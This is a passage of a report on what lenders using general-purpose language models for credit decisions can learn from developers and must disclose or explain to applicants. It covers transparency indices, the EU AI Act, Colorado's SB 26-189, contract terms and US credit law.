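If the software always picks the most likely token, repeating the same query may add little, so the lender can vary the wording of its instructions instead. Mayne and colleagues tried 50 wordings of their income task on one model and found its predictions stable except in a narrow band where it was nearly undecided. A single query is therefore least reliable for borderline applicants.

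The check's result can depend on how much the lender changes a factor. Cutting the debt ratio to 40%, for example, might have had no effect even in combination with other changes. The lender can test only factors that someone thinks of, and the results apply only to this application and this version of the model. Testing the five versions in the table took 1,000 queries, which may be too many for every application but is manageable for a disputed refusal. If a stated reason has no effect alone or in combination with the others, the loan officer should leave it out of the letter and reconsider the recommendation.

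## What do developers tell deployers, and is it enough?

Developers publish a good deal about their models, but very little about how well a model does the specific job a deployer needs. A lender can usually find out whether the developer permits the model's use in lending, how the model scored on public benchmarks and when the developer will retire a version. The lender usually can't learn how accurate the model is on loan applications or whether it treats different groups of applicants alike, and the developer may never have tested either. The law requires developers to give deployers some further information, and a contract can require more.

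### The documents a lender can read

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that give a model's intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. Developers of frontier models now often publish a much longer system card, which covers the model and safeguards such as filters. It typically reports tests for dangerous capabilities, misuse and misaligned behaviour.

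A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for instance, barred customers from automating credit decisions without human review, so it would have allowed a lender's system in which a loan officer reviews each recommendation. Release notes and change logs record what changed in each new version.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, measures how much companies disclose in such documents. A company earns a point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough about its flagship model. Thirty-four of the indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

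Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two members of the team scored each indicator independently, agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies did worst on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they earned 15% of the available points. They earned 25% on how much people use the model and for what, and 26% on computing power.

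The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. Changes in the measurement could account for much of the fall. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. According to the team's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it approached agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. Four newcomers with low scores also pulled the average down, and the other nine companies averaged 49. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The index can't separate such cases from the effect of the new indicators.

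The scores for Claude 4, the Anthropic model in the 2025 index, roughly indicate what a lender could learn from a leading closed-weight developer's public documents.

| The lender's question | What the index found for Claude 4 |
|---|---|
| May we use it for lending? | Anthropic earned all five points for its usage policy, so the lender could look this up |
| Will we hear about new versions? | There was a change log, as at every company |
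| What risks did the developer test for? | Anthropic published results at release and named outside evaluators, but did not supply what others would need to repeat the tests |
| What did the model learn from? | Anthropic earned 3 of 12 points on how it acquired its data and none of the 5 on the data's properties |
| Did the benchmark questions appear in the training data? | Anthropic did not disclose this, and nor did any other company |
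| How accurate is it on loan applications, and for which applicants? | No indicator covers this |

A model that saw a benchmark's questions in training can score well without being good at the task. Twelve of the 13 companies published results for their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to check those results.

The last row is a bigger problem for the lender, and more disclosure of the same kind would not solve it. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and no developer can test them all. Even IBM's score of 95 does not indicate how well its model would judge loan applications.

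Disclosure may also change from one release to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the indicators to 41 models, or groups of variants, to compare disclosures within model families. It covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The later stages probably have a more direct effect on how a model responds to a lender's instructions.

### A version for buyers

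German public authorities have a problem similar to the lender's, and *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to help them choose a model. The researchers work at Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports. They tested 39 models, most of them open-weight, on tasks such as summarising official documents. They also rated how transparent the developers were about each model.

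The transparency rating has 21 questions, 20 of which come from an EU documentation form. A model gets 0 points on a question if there is no information, 1 if there is some and 2 if it is clear and verifiable, for a maximum of 42. Two people scored the models from developers' websites, model cards and technical papers. An AI agent also scored them, and a team member reviewed the 27% of cases in which it disagreed with the humans.

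Scores ranged from 18 to 38 and averaged 27. Apertus 70B, from the Swiss project that publishes its training data and pipeline, scored highest. Nearly all developers described their model's architecture, but for 38 of the 39 models they did not say which types of AI system the model suits. For 15 models, they gave no information on measures against bias in the training data.

Models from developers that had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice averaged 27.6 points, slightly more than the 26.3 for other models. But one of the 21 questions gives two points for having signed. Without it, the signatories' models would average 25.6 and fall slightly behind. The other group included more open-weight models, and releasing a model's weights also reveals its architecture, so this difference doesn't show that signing makes developers less open.

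MÖVE's method would be more useful to a lender than its ranking. Three of the questions are about computation and energy, which have little bearing on loan decisions, and none covers test results. Besides reviewing documents, Dalerci and colleagues ran every model on the kind of work their buyers do, and a lender could do the same with its past loans.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes the developer of a general-purpose model from the provider of a finished system. Under Article 53, the developer must give information to firms that intend to build the model into an AI system, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The minimum, set out in Annex XII, includes the model's intended tasks, usage policy, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data.

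Test results are not on that list. The developer must record them in a separate set of documents, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. A firm building a lending product on the model has no express right to see the results.

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025, AGORA copy) gives developers a way to show that they comply, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks who should receive each item. Integrators get the origin of the training data and the methods used to clean it. Only regulators can request the description of the training process, the data's main characteristics and the measures against bias.

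Under the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories promise to answer an integrator's request for more information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the integrator needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own duties under the Act. An integrator could use this to request test results, though the developer may still refuse to reveal trade secrets.

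A lender that builds its own system on the API probably counts as an integrator, because the Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that buys a finished product does not have an integrator's claim on the model's developer. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the EU market on 2 August 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

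Article 13 comes much closer to what the lender needs. It covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the measures for human oversight and help the deployer interpret the output.

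But this duty falls on the provider of the lending system, not the developer of the general-purpose model inside it. An integrator has to measure accuracy itself, because Annex XII does not entitle it to the developer's results, which would rarely concern lending anyway. A lender that built its own system would be the provider and would have to produce this information itself.

### Colorado's rules for developers

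Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives deployers a right to information. The right applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, employment and housing, when an automated system materially influences the outcome. Here is how the bill's requirements compare with the EU form.

| The lender's question | EU form, for integrators | Colorado, for deployers |
|---|---|---|
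| Is lending an intended use? | Intended or restricted uses | Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones |
| What data trained the model? | Type, origin and cleaning methods | Categories of data, as far as the developer knows them |
| Is the model biased? | No; regulators can request the measures taken against bias in the data | Only if this is a known limitation or risk |
| How did it do in tests? | No field for this | No specific requirement |
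| Has it changed? | An updated form | Notice of material updates |
| How should staff check its output? | No field for this | Instructions for monitoring and human review |

Update notices could be especially valuable. A developer must tell deployers within a reasonable time about any change, including to weights or default settings, that it should know is likely to materially affect the system's results. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that they are out. An unannounced change that shifted loan recommendations would break this rule, if the rule applied to the lender's model.

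The developer's duty may well not apply to a general-purpose model. The developer owes these documents and notices only if the system "was marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold, or licensed" to influence such decisions. A company that sells a model for writing, coding and analysis has arguably done none of these. If a lender then writes a system prompt that makes the model act as a credit analyst, the lender becomes a deployer with duties to its applicants, but the developer may not owe the lender any of these documents or notices.

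The lender can reasonably respond that it configured the system for lending, and that the provision does not specify who must have configured the system. By contrast, the part on liability for discrimination refers to uses configured or contracted for "by the developer". But another subsection counts against the lender, because it applies the duties when the developer creates a system for consequential decisions, or learns that someone is using it for them in a way "consistent with the intended and contracted uses". A company is also not a developer under the definition if someone builds its component into a lending system without its actual knowledge.

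There may even be no developer. Anyone who deliberately changes a system's use so that the statute begins to cover it normally becomes its developer, which in this case would be the lender. But the definition excludes organisations that develop a system for internal purposes and don't offer it to others.

A usage policy that forbids consequential decisions further strengthens the developer's position. The statute excludes conversational tools that have such a policy, provided that nobody has configured or intended them for those decisions. A lender that ignored the policy would probably lose this exclusion, because it intended that use, and would gain no right to documents. Applicants would also lose out, because the lender has to pass on details such as the model's version only to the extent that the developer has supplied them.

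The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would address part of the problem. An integrator that builds a product on another company's covered system would have to make reasonable efforts to get that company's documentation and make it available to customers. The draft gives the example of a firm that builds an application on third-party language models and sells it to businesses that add their own data.

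This would help a lender that buys a finished product, and an integrator that sold the product for lending would owe the lender its own documentation even without the rule. But the rule covers only documents that the statute already requires the upstream developer to create. If the model's developer doesn't have to create any, the integrator has nothing to pass on. The draft also cites the wrong section of the statute for these documents, the one on deployers' disclosures, but the department could easily correct this.

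Two other draft rules are more ambitious. The first would let a developer withhold information only if it is a trade secret or the law protects it. The developer would have to name the legal authority for withholding it and, for a trade secret, find another way to give the deployer enough information. The second would have developers provide, "as appropriate", instructions for working out the primary factors behind an output that influenced a particular decision. No reliable method for doing this exists for a frontier model, so the most a developer could honestly offer is a procedure for changing facts in an application and comparing the results.

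### Federal agencies and hospitals

The US federal government also uses its position as a customer to get information. In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies buying language models to obtain documents including a usage policy; a model, system or data card; and guidance for users. The vendor must also offer a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, such as evaluation results.

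The memorandum is meant to ensure that models are truthful and ideologically neutral, so an agency could satisfy it without learning whether a model treats applicants for a benefit fairly. It gives private lenders no rights, but it may still help them, because a developer that has written a document for federal customers can easily give it to others.

American health regulators went further with a rule known as HTI-1, published in January 2024. It required developers of certified health-record software to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. These covered the tool's training data, its performance on outside data, measures of its fairness and the schedule for updates. A lender would want nearly the same list. In December 2025 the regulators proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5.

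HTI-1 was designed mainly for tools with a defined purpose, such as predicting which patients will develop sepsis. The developer of such a tool can measure its accuracy before selling it. The developer of a general-purpose model could fill in the fields on training data and updates, but nobody could fill in the rest until someone decided what the model was predicting.

### What a contract can add

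The most useful contract term for a lender in Colorado may be a sentence stating that the developer licenses the model for use in credit decisions. The lender could then argue much more confidently that the developer owes it the statutory documents and notices. For the same reason, a developer might refuse to include the sentence, or charge more for it. If the developer refused, the lender would at least know that the developer did not want to take responsibility for this use of the model.

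Version pinning means the developer keeps serving one fixed version of the model until an agreed date. This keeps the lender's test results relevant, but only if the pinning clause covers hidden system prompts, filters and the software that runs the model as well as the weights. The contract could fix all of these, or at least require the developer to give notice when they change.

The notice period should be long enough for the lender to rerun its tests on past loans and, if necessary, switch models. Urgent security fixes are a fair exception. The developer could make these at once and tell the lender the same day, so that the lender can pause automated recommendations until it has repeated its most important tests. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not disclose how they number and retire versions, so with some suppliers the lender would have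 to negotiate to get even this basic information.

A clause on test results should name the results the lender wants. Benchmark scores are already public, so it would be more useful to ask for any tests on financial documents, any comparison across names, nationalities or dialects, the prompts used, and the failures the developer already knows about. If the developer has run no such tests, it should have to say so, since the lender could otherwise assume that the tests found no problems. The clause could use the Code of Practice's 14-day limit as the deadline for answering later questions.

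A realistic audit clause would let the lender run its own large-scale tests and read reports by independent examiners who have seen more than the lender has. It should also require the developer to cooperate if a financial regulator asks questions the lender can't answer.

Help with individual cases is the contract term that is hardest to get and matters most to applicants. When someone disputes a refusal, the developer could confirm which model version produced the recommendation, rerun the application on it, and check whether a hidden instruction or filter affected the result. It could also let an examiner read the model's raw reasoning under a duty of confidentiality. The developer would have to store these records, which contain applicants' financial details, so the contract should limit how long it keeps them and who can see them. These steps would not guarantee a faithful explanation,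 but they could reveal an error that the lender would not have found without the developer's help.

In the EU, an integrator or lender that counts as the provider of a high-risk system has some legal support in these negotiations. Article 25 of the AI Act requires that provider and its component suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply.

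Colorado voids contract clauses that would protect a developer or a deployer from paying damages for its own part in a discriminatory decision. It makes an exception for a developer that complied with its disclosure duties and never intended its system for such decisions, which can still ask a lender using the system to cover its losses. A lender that adapts a general-purpose model could therefore receive no documents and also have to pay the developer's damages.

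Large banks can negotiate over these terms. A small lender will usually have to accept the standard ones, but it can still choose its supplier. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A small lender might also buy from an integrator that has already negotiated good terms with a developer. If none of them will promise a fixed version and notice of changes, the lender could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the version would change only when the lender changed it.

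## What must a deployer disclose about its use of a model?

EU law mostly requires deployers to disclose that they use AI, which they can do without knowing how the model works. Few of these duties apply to the lender yet. The rules in force since August 2026 mainly concern chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition. A lender that uses a model only to advise its loan officers has no duty under the AI Act to tell applicants about it until 2 December 2027, and a system already in use by then may remain exempt for longer.

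A company can be a deployer even if it can't inspect the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a company as the deployer if it decides what to use a system for and how, even if it has no technical control over the system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

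### Chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and gives providers two duties. If people interact with the system directly, the provider must design it so that they learn by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with AI. If the system generates text, images, audio or video, the provider must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks.

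Deployers must also inform anyone they expose to a system that recognises emotions or categorises people by biometric traits. They must label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to *AI Transparency*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, fines for breaking any of these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller firms face a lower cap.

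Article 50 does not require the lender to tell applicants about the model's recommendation. The duty to disclose AI covers only direct interaction, and the Commission's examples of systems outside it include "backend decision-support systems" whose output the user merely sees. Here, the applicant interacts with the loan officer, not the model. Even if the model drafts the refusal letter, the lender need not disclose this under Article 50(1) as long as the officer properly reviews and sends the letter, rather than merely having the chance to intervene.

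The lender would have more to disclose if it added a chatbot that asked applicants about their income, or an AI agent that emailed them for missing payslips. If the lender built the chatbot itself, it would be the provider and would have to tell applicants that they were dealing with an AI, but if it used a finished product unchanged and under the supplier's name, the supplier would have this duty. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for.

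The European Commission considers several kinds of notice insufficient on their own, including a clause in the terms and conditions, a vague label such as "assistant", a general line like "Services on this website use AI", and a purely technical statement that a system uses language models. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but reminders are likely to be necessary where people are at greater risk of being misled, as with financial advice. A provider can omit the notice only if the use of AI is obvious, meaning that an average user would have almost no doubt about it. A helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't meet that test, but an internal tool for trained staff can.

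The deployer duties could apply to the lender if, for instance, it used software to detect stress in applicants' voices. The Act defines emotion recognition as drawing inferences from biometric data, so the definition does not cover a model that detects distress in the wording of a letter.

### What changes when a system is high-risk

The applicant's right to know about the recommendation comes from the rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Most deployer duties do not require deployers to find out why a system made a decision, although Article 86 gives people a separate right to an explanation.

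Under Article 26, deployers of most high-risk systems that make or help to make decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to the system. The lender must therefore give notice even if a loan officer has the final say. The article does not specify when deployers must give this notice or what else it should contain. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The lender can combine this notice with any that Article 50 requires.

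Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. A credit model assesses applicants, so this duty probably wouldn't cover the loan officers who read its recommendations. It would cover them if the lender used a high-risk system to evaluate their performance.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

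A lender that never compares refusal rates between groups is unlikely to find a reason to report a risk, so a careless lender could end up with less to report than a careful one. The AI Act's monitoring duty is meant to prevent this, but financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfil that duty by complying with those rules. The Act may therefore add little to the monitoring that a bank already does.

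Deployers must keep a system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control those logs. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. A lender using a closed-weight model can store each application, the instructions it sent, the reply, the date and the model version. The lender does not control the developer's record of the model's raw reasoning, so it can comply fully and still lack the record an investigator might most want to see.

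Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
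- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The lender can write most of the assessment from knowledge of its own business, but the risks are harder to describe. It could write that the model might treat applicants with foreign names less favourably, but without tests it couldn't say whether the model does so, or by how much. Under the Act, it must take account of the provider's information, but that may not show this either. The lender must send the results to the national authority and update the assessment when circumstances change, so the authority will at least know which lenders use such systems.

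### Later dates and an exemption for existing systems

These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

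A system on the market or in service before the new date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private lender that starts using its model in November 2027 might therefore not have to notify applicants under Article 26, while a competitor that starts a month later would have to.

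This exemption may not last long for a lender that relies on a closed-weight model. A recital to the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Replacing the model could well qualify, because a new model may be more or less accurate and may treat groups differently. Developers retire their models regularly, so the lender can't put off a replacement indefinitely. An update that the lender doesn't know about could conceivably end the exemption too.

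The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies to all deployers. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

Another change allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The lender could use such data to assess risks by checking whether refusal rates differ by ethnicity, but the regulation does not oblige it to do so.

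### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The lender would probably become a provider if it used an ordinary office chatbot to assess loan applications. A lender that builds its own system on a developer's API is probably a provider already.

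*Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU data protection and AI, gives the example of a financial institution that repurposes a fraud-detection system to assess credit risk. The institution becomes responsible for making the system comply in its new use. The original developer must still share information about the system's capabilities, limitations and risks.

Becoming a provider adds a lot of work. The lender would need its own evidence of the system's accuracy and robustness, a quality management system, technical documentation, an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements, a declaration of conformity and an entry in an EU database.

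The 2026 amendments specify that the firm behind the original system must give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. But the firm is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The lender would then have to rely on its written agreement with the supplier, which Article 25 also requires. The amendments also allow authorities to fine firms that breach either duty.

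| Duty | Applies from | What the lender must know | Does a closed-weight model prevent compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with a chatbot, if the lender built it | 2 August 2026 | Where applicants encounter the chatbot | No |
| Disclose deepfakes, unreviewed public-interest text and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | What it publishes and what its tools do | No |
| Tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved | 2 December 2027 | Which decisions the model contributes to | No |
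| Keep logs | 2 December 2027 | What it sent and received | No, but the raw reasoning will be missing |
| Follow instructions and monitor the system | 2 December 2027 | The system's intended use and how its results change over time | No, but silent changes make monitoring harder |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 | Who could suffer harm, and how | No, but the account of the risks may be weak without testing |
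| Meet a provider's duties, if the lender counts as one | 2 December 2027 | How accurate and robust the system is, and how it was developed | Possibly, if the developer withholds information |

### Do notices work?

New York City has enforced a notice requirement for automated hiring tools since July 2023, but few employers appear to have given notice. Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

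*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. A missing notice could mean that an employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

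The audits that employers published may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so if a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. An employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished.

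In December 2025, the State Comptroller's auditors reported that the city had done little to enforce the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department. Complaints are a poor way to enforce a notice requirement, because a person who never receives a notice usually doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

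The EU rules avoid part of New York's problem. They cover systems that merely assist a decision. Lenders must also notify the authority of their rights assessments, so it can check whether those lenders inform applicants. But the exemption for existing systems could recreate the uncertainty. In 2028, a refusal letter with no notice could mean that the lender used no model, used an exempt one, or broke the law.

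Organisations that disclose their use of AI may lose trust by doing so. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, analysts, managers, investment funds and others. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The effect held for voluntary and mandatory disclosure and for different wordings of the notice. It was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a sense that using AI is a less legitimate way to do the work.

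Participants lost even more trust when a third party exposed the use of AI. A lender therefore does better to disclose if it expects to be found out, but otherwise it has a reason to stay silent. This is a good argument for requiring lenders to give notice and checking that they do.

A notice may lower trust and still serve its purpose. The European Commission says one purpose of the chatbot notice is to help people calibrate their trust, and an applicant who trusts an unproven model less may be right to do so. The experiments did not test whether participants' judgements became more accurate. They also did not study people in a loan applicant's position, who may need the money whether or not they trust the lender.

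The case for notice rests largely on what an applicant can do with it. Someone who doesn't know a model was involved is unlikely to ask what it contributed, suspect that it misread a bank statement, or complain about it to a regulator. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, few end-users made notice a priority, but most of them were using chatbots and already knew they were dealing with a model. A refused applicant may have no other way to find out. Giving notice also takes little effort, and to do it accurately the lender has to keep track of which decisions involve a model.

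A lender could go beyond the legal minimum with a brief notice: "A language model read your application and recommended refusing it. A loan officer made the final decision. You can ask us to explain the decision or review it." The lender can write this truthfully without access to the model's weights, provided it can explain the decision and review it on request.

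## What must a deployer do when it has to give reasons for a decision?

A deployer that has to give reasons must find out which factors counted against the person and state them accurately. It can't just copy the reasons that a language model writes, because these often leave out factors that changed the output. American credit law already imposes this duty on a lender when it refuses an applicant. EU law gives people a right to ask for an explanation, and from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require a disclosure after a refusal that an automated system materially influenced. None of these laws requires the lender to understand the model's internal computation, but a lender that lets an opaque model determine the outcome may have no accurate reasons to give.

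### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer as not creditworthy enough.

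The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that an agency might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

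The lender could follow the Court's suggestion without access to the model's weights. For example, it could tell the applicant in the earlier invented test that a longer credit history would have cut the chance of the model recommending refusal from 70% to 31%. It would also have to admit that the model gives different recommendations on identical facts, and a court might still find that the figures don't explain the procedure the lender applied.

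The right mainly concerns decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It may still apply when a loan officer signs the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A separate company produced that score, but the same reasoning could apply to an officer who almost always follows the model's recommendation.

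Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it applies even when an officer has real influence over the decision. A refused applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for the explanation, and it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

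An applicant would probably have to wait until 2 December 2027 to use the right in Article 86, and possibly longer if the lender's system was already in use by then. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk is in Chapter III of the Act, along with the duties for such systems. The European Commission drafted the 2026 postponement for that chapter. The date is not certain, because Article 86 itself is in Chapter IX, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so an applicant could argue that the right already exists.

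### Specific reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give applicants who are refused credit a right to the principal reasons. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and a notice of refusal must either include the reasons or explain how to request them. A statement that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards, or failed to reach a qualifying score, is too vague. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, whether it used a scorecard, a language model or a loan officer to assess the application.

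The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this rule to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that lenders cannot excuse noncompliance by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders may not check the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is different.

The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and it is uncertain whether the circulars still stand. Even without them, lenders would have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the regulation requires it. The American Financial Services Association, the lenders' own trade association, accepts this in its comment letter *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), which describes the federal standard as one that the bureau has confirmed "applies even to creditors using complex algorithms".

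### What Colorado requires of deployers

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires a deployer to give people clear and conspicuous notice, before it uses an automated system, that the system will influence the decision. The notice must include instructions for getting more information. A prominent link or sign near the place where people apply is enough.

If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to provide:

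- a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the system played in it
- instructions for requesting the system's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision

The Colorado General Assembly limited the second item, requiring a deployer to supply those details only to the extent that the developer has given it the necessary information under the developer's own disclosure duties. This limit does not apply to the first item, so a lender whose developer has told it nothing still has to describe what the model did, even if it cannot give a version number.

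A deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it is withholding something. For at least three years, it must keep the records needed to show compliance. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, so a refused applicant can't sue under it.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares Colorado's statute with California's rules, which take effect on the same day. California's rules apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Colorado's statute reaches further because it also covers systems that only guide or assist a decision, as long as they materially influence it. It also has no exemption for small organisations.

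| Law | Does it cover a recommendation to a loan officer? | What the lender must explain | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Possibly, if the officer relies on it heavily | How it used the applicant's data to reach the result | Normally one month from the request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, probably from 2 December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated |
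| Regulation B | Yes, as it covers refusals however the lender makes them | The specific principal reasons | Normally 30 days from a complete application, or from a later request for the reasons |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, if it materially influences the decision | The decision and the system's role | 30 days from the decision |

The words "principal reasons" do not appear in Colorado's disclosure duty. The attorney general's draft rules would add them.

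### Colorado's draft rule on models that nobody can explain

The draft that the Colorado Department of Law filed on 11 August 2026 would require a deployer's disclosure to give the principal reasons for a decision "with specificity". "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal policies would not. If a reason was an inference, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. If it was a risk score, the deployer would have to disclose the score.

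Under two further clauses on opaque systems, a deployer would not comply if it could not explain how the system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it was "not able to accurately explain the principal reason(s)" for that influence. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers won't be able to use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor can't produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

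The US Chamber of Commerce objects to this consequence in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), calling the clauses an "explainability mandate" that would in effect ban any system that can't be reverse-engineered to explain individual decisions. The Chamber also argues that the draft goes beyond the statute, which requires only a plain-language description and leaves further detail to a separate request.

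The argument about the statute has some force, because the legislature could have written "principal reasons" into the disclosure duty and did not. But it told the attorney general to clarify what these disclosures must contain so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information". It also defined human review in a way that assumes a reviewer can learn the principal factors behind an output. A court could reasonably decide either way.

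The Chamber's appeal to trade secrets is weaker. The trade secret exception protects information that a deployer knows but has a legal reason to withhold, so it does not help a lender that does not know why the model recommended refusal.

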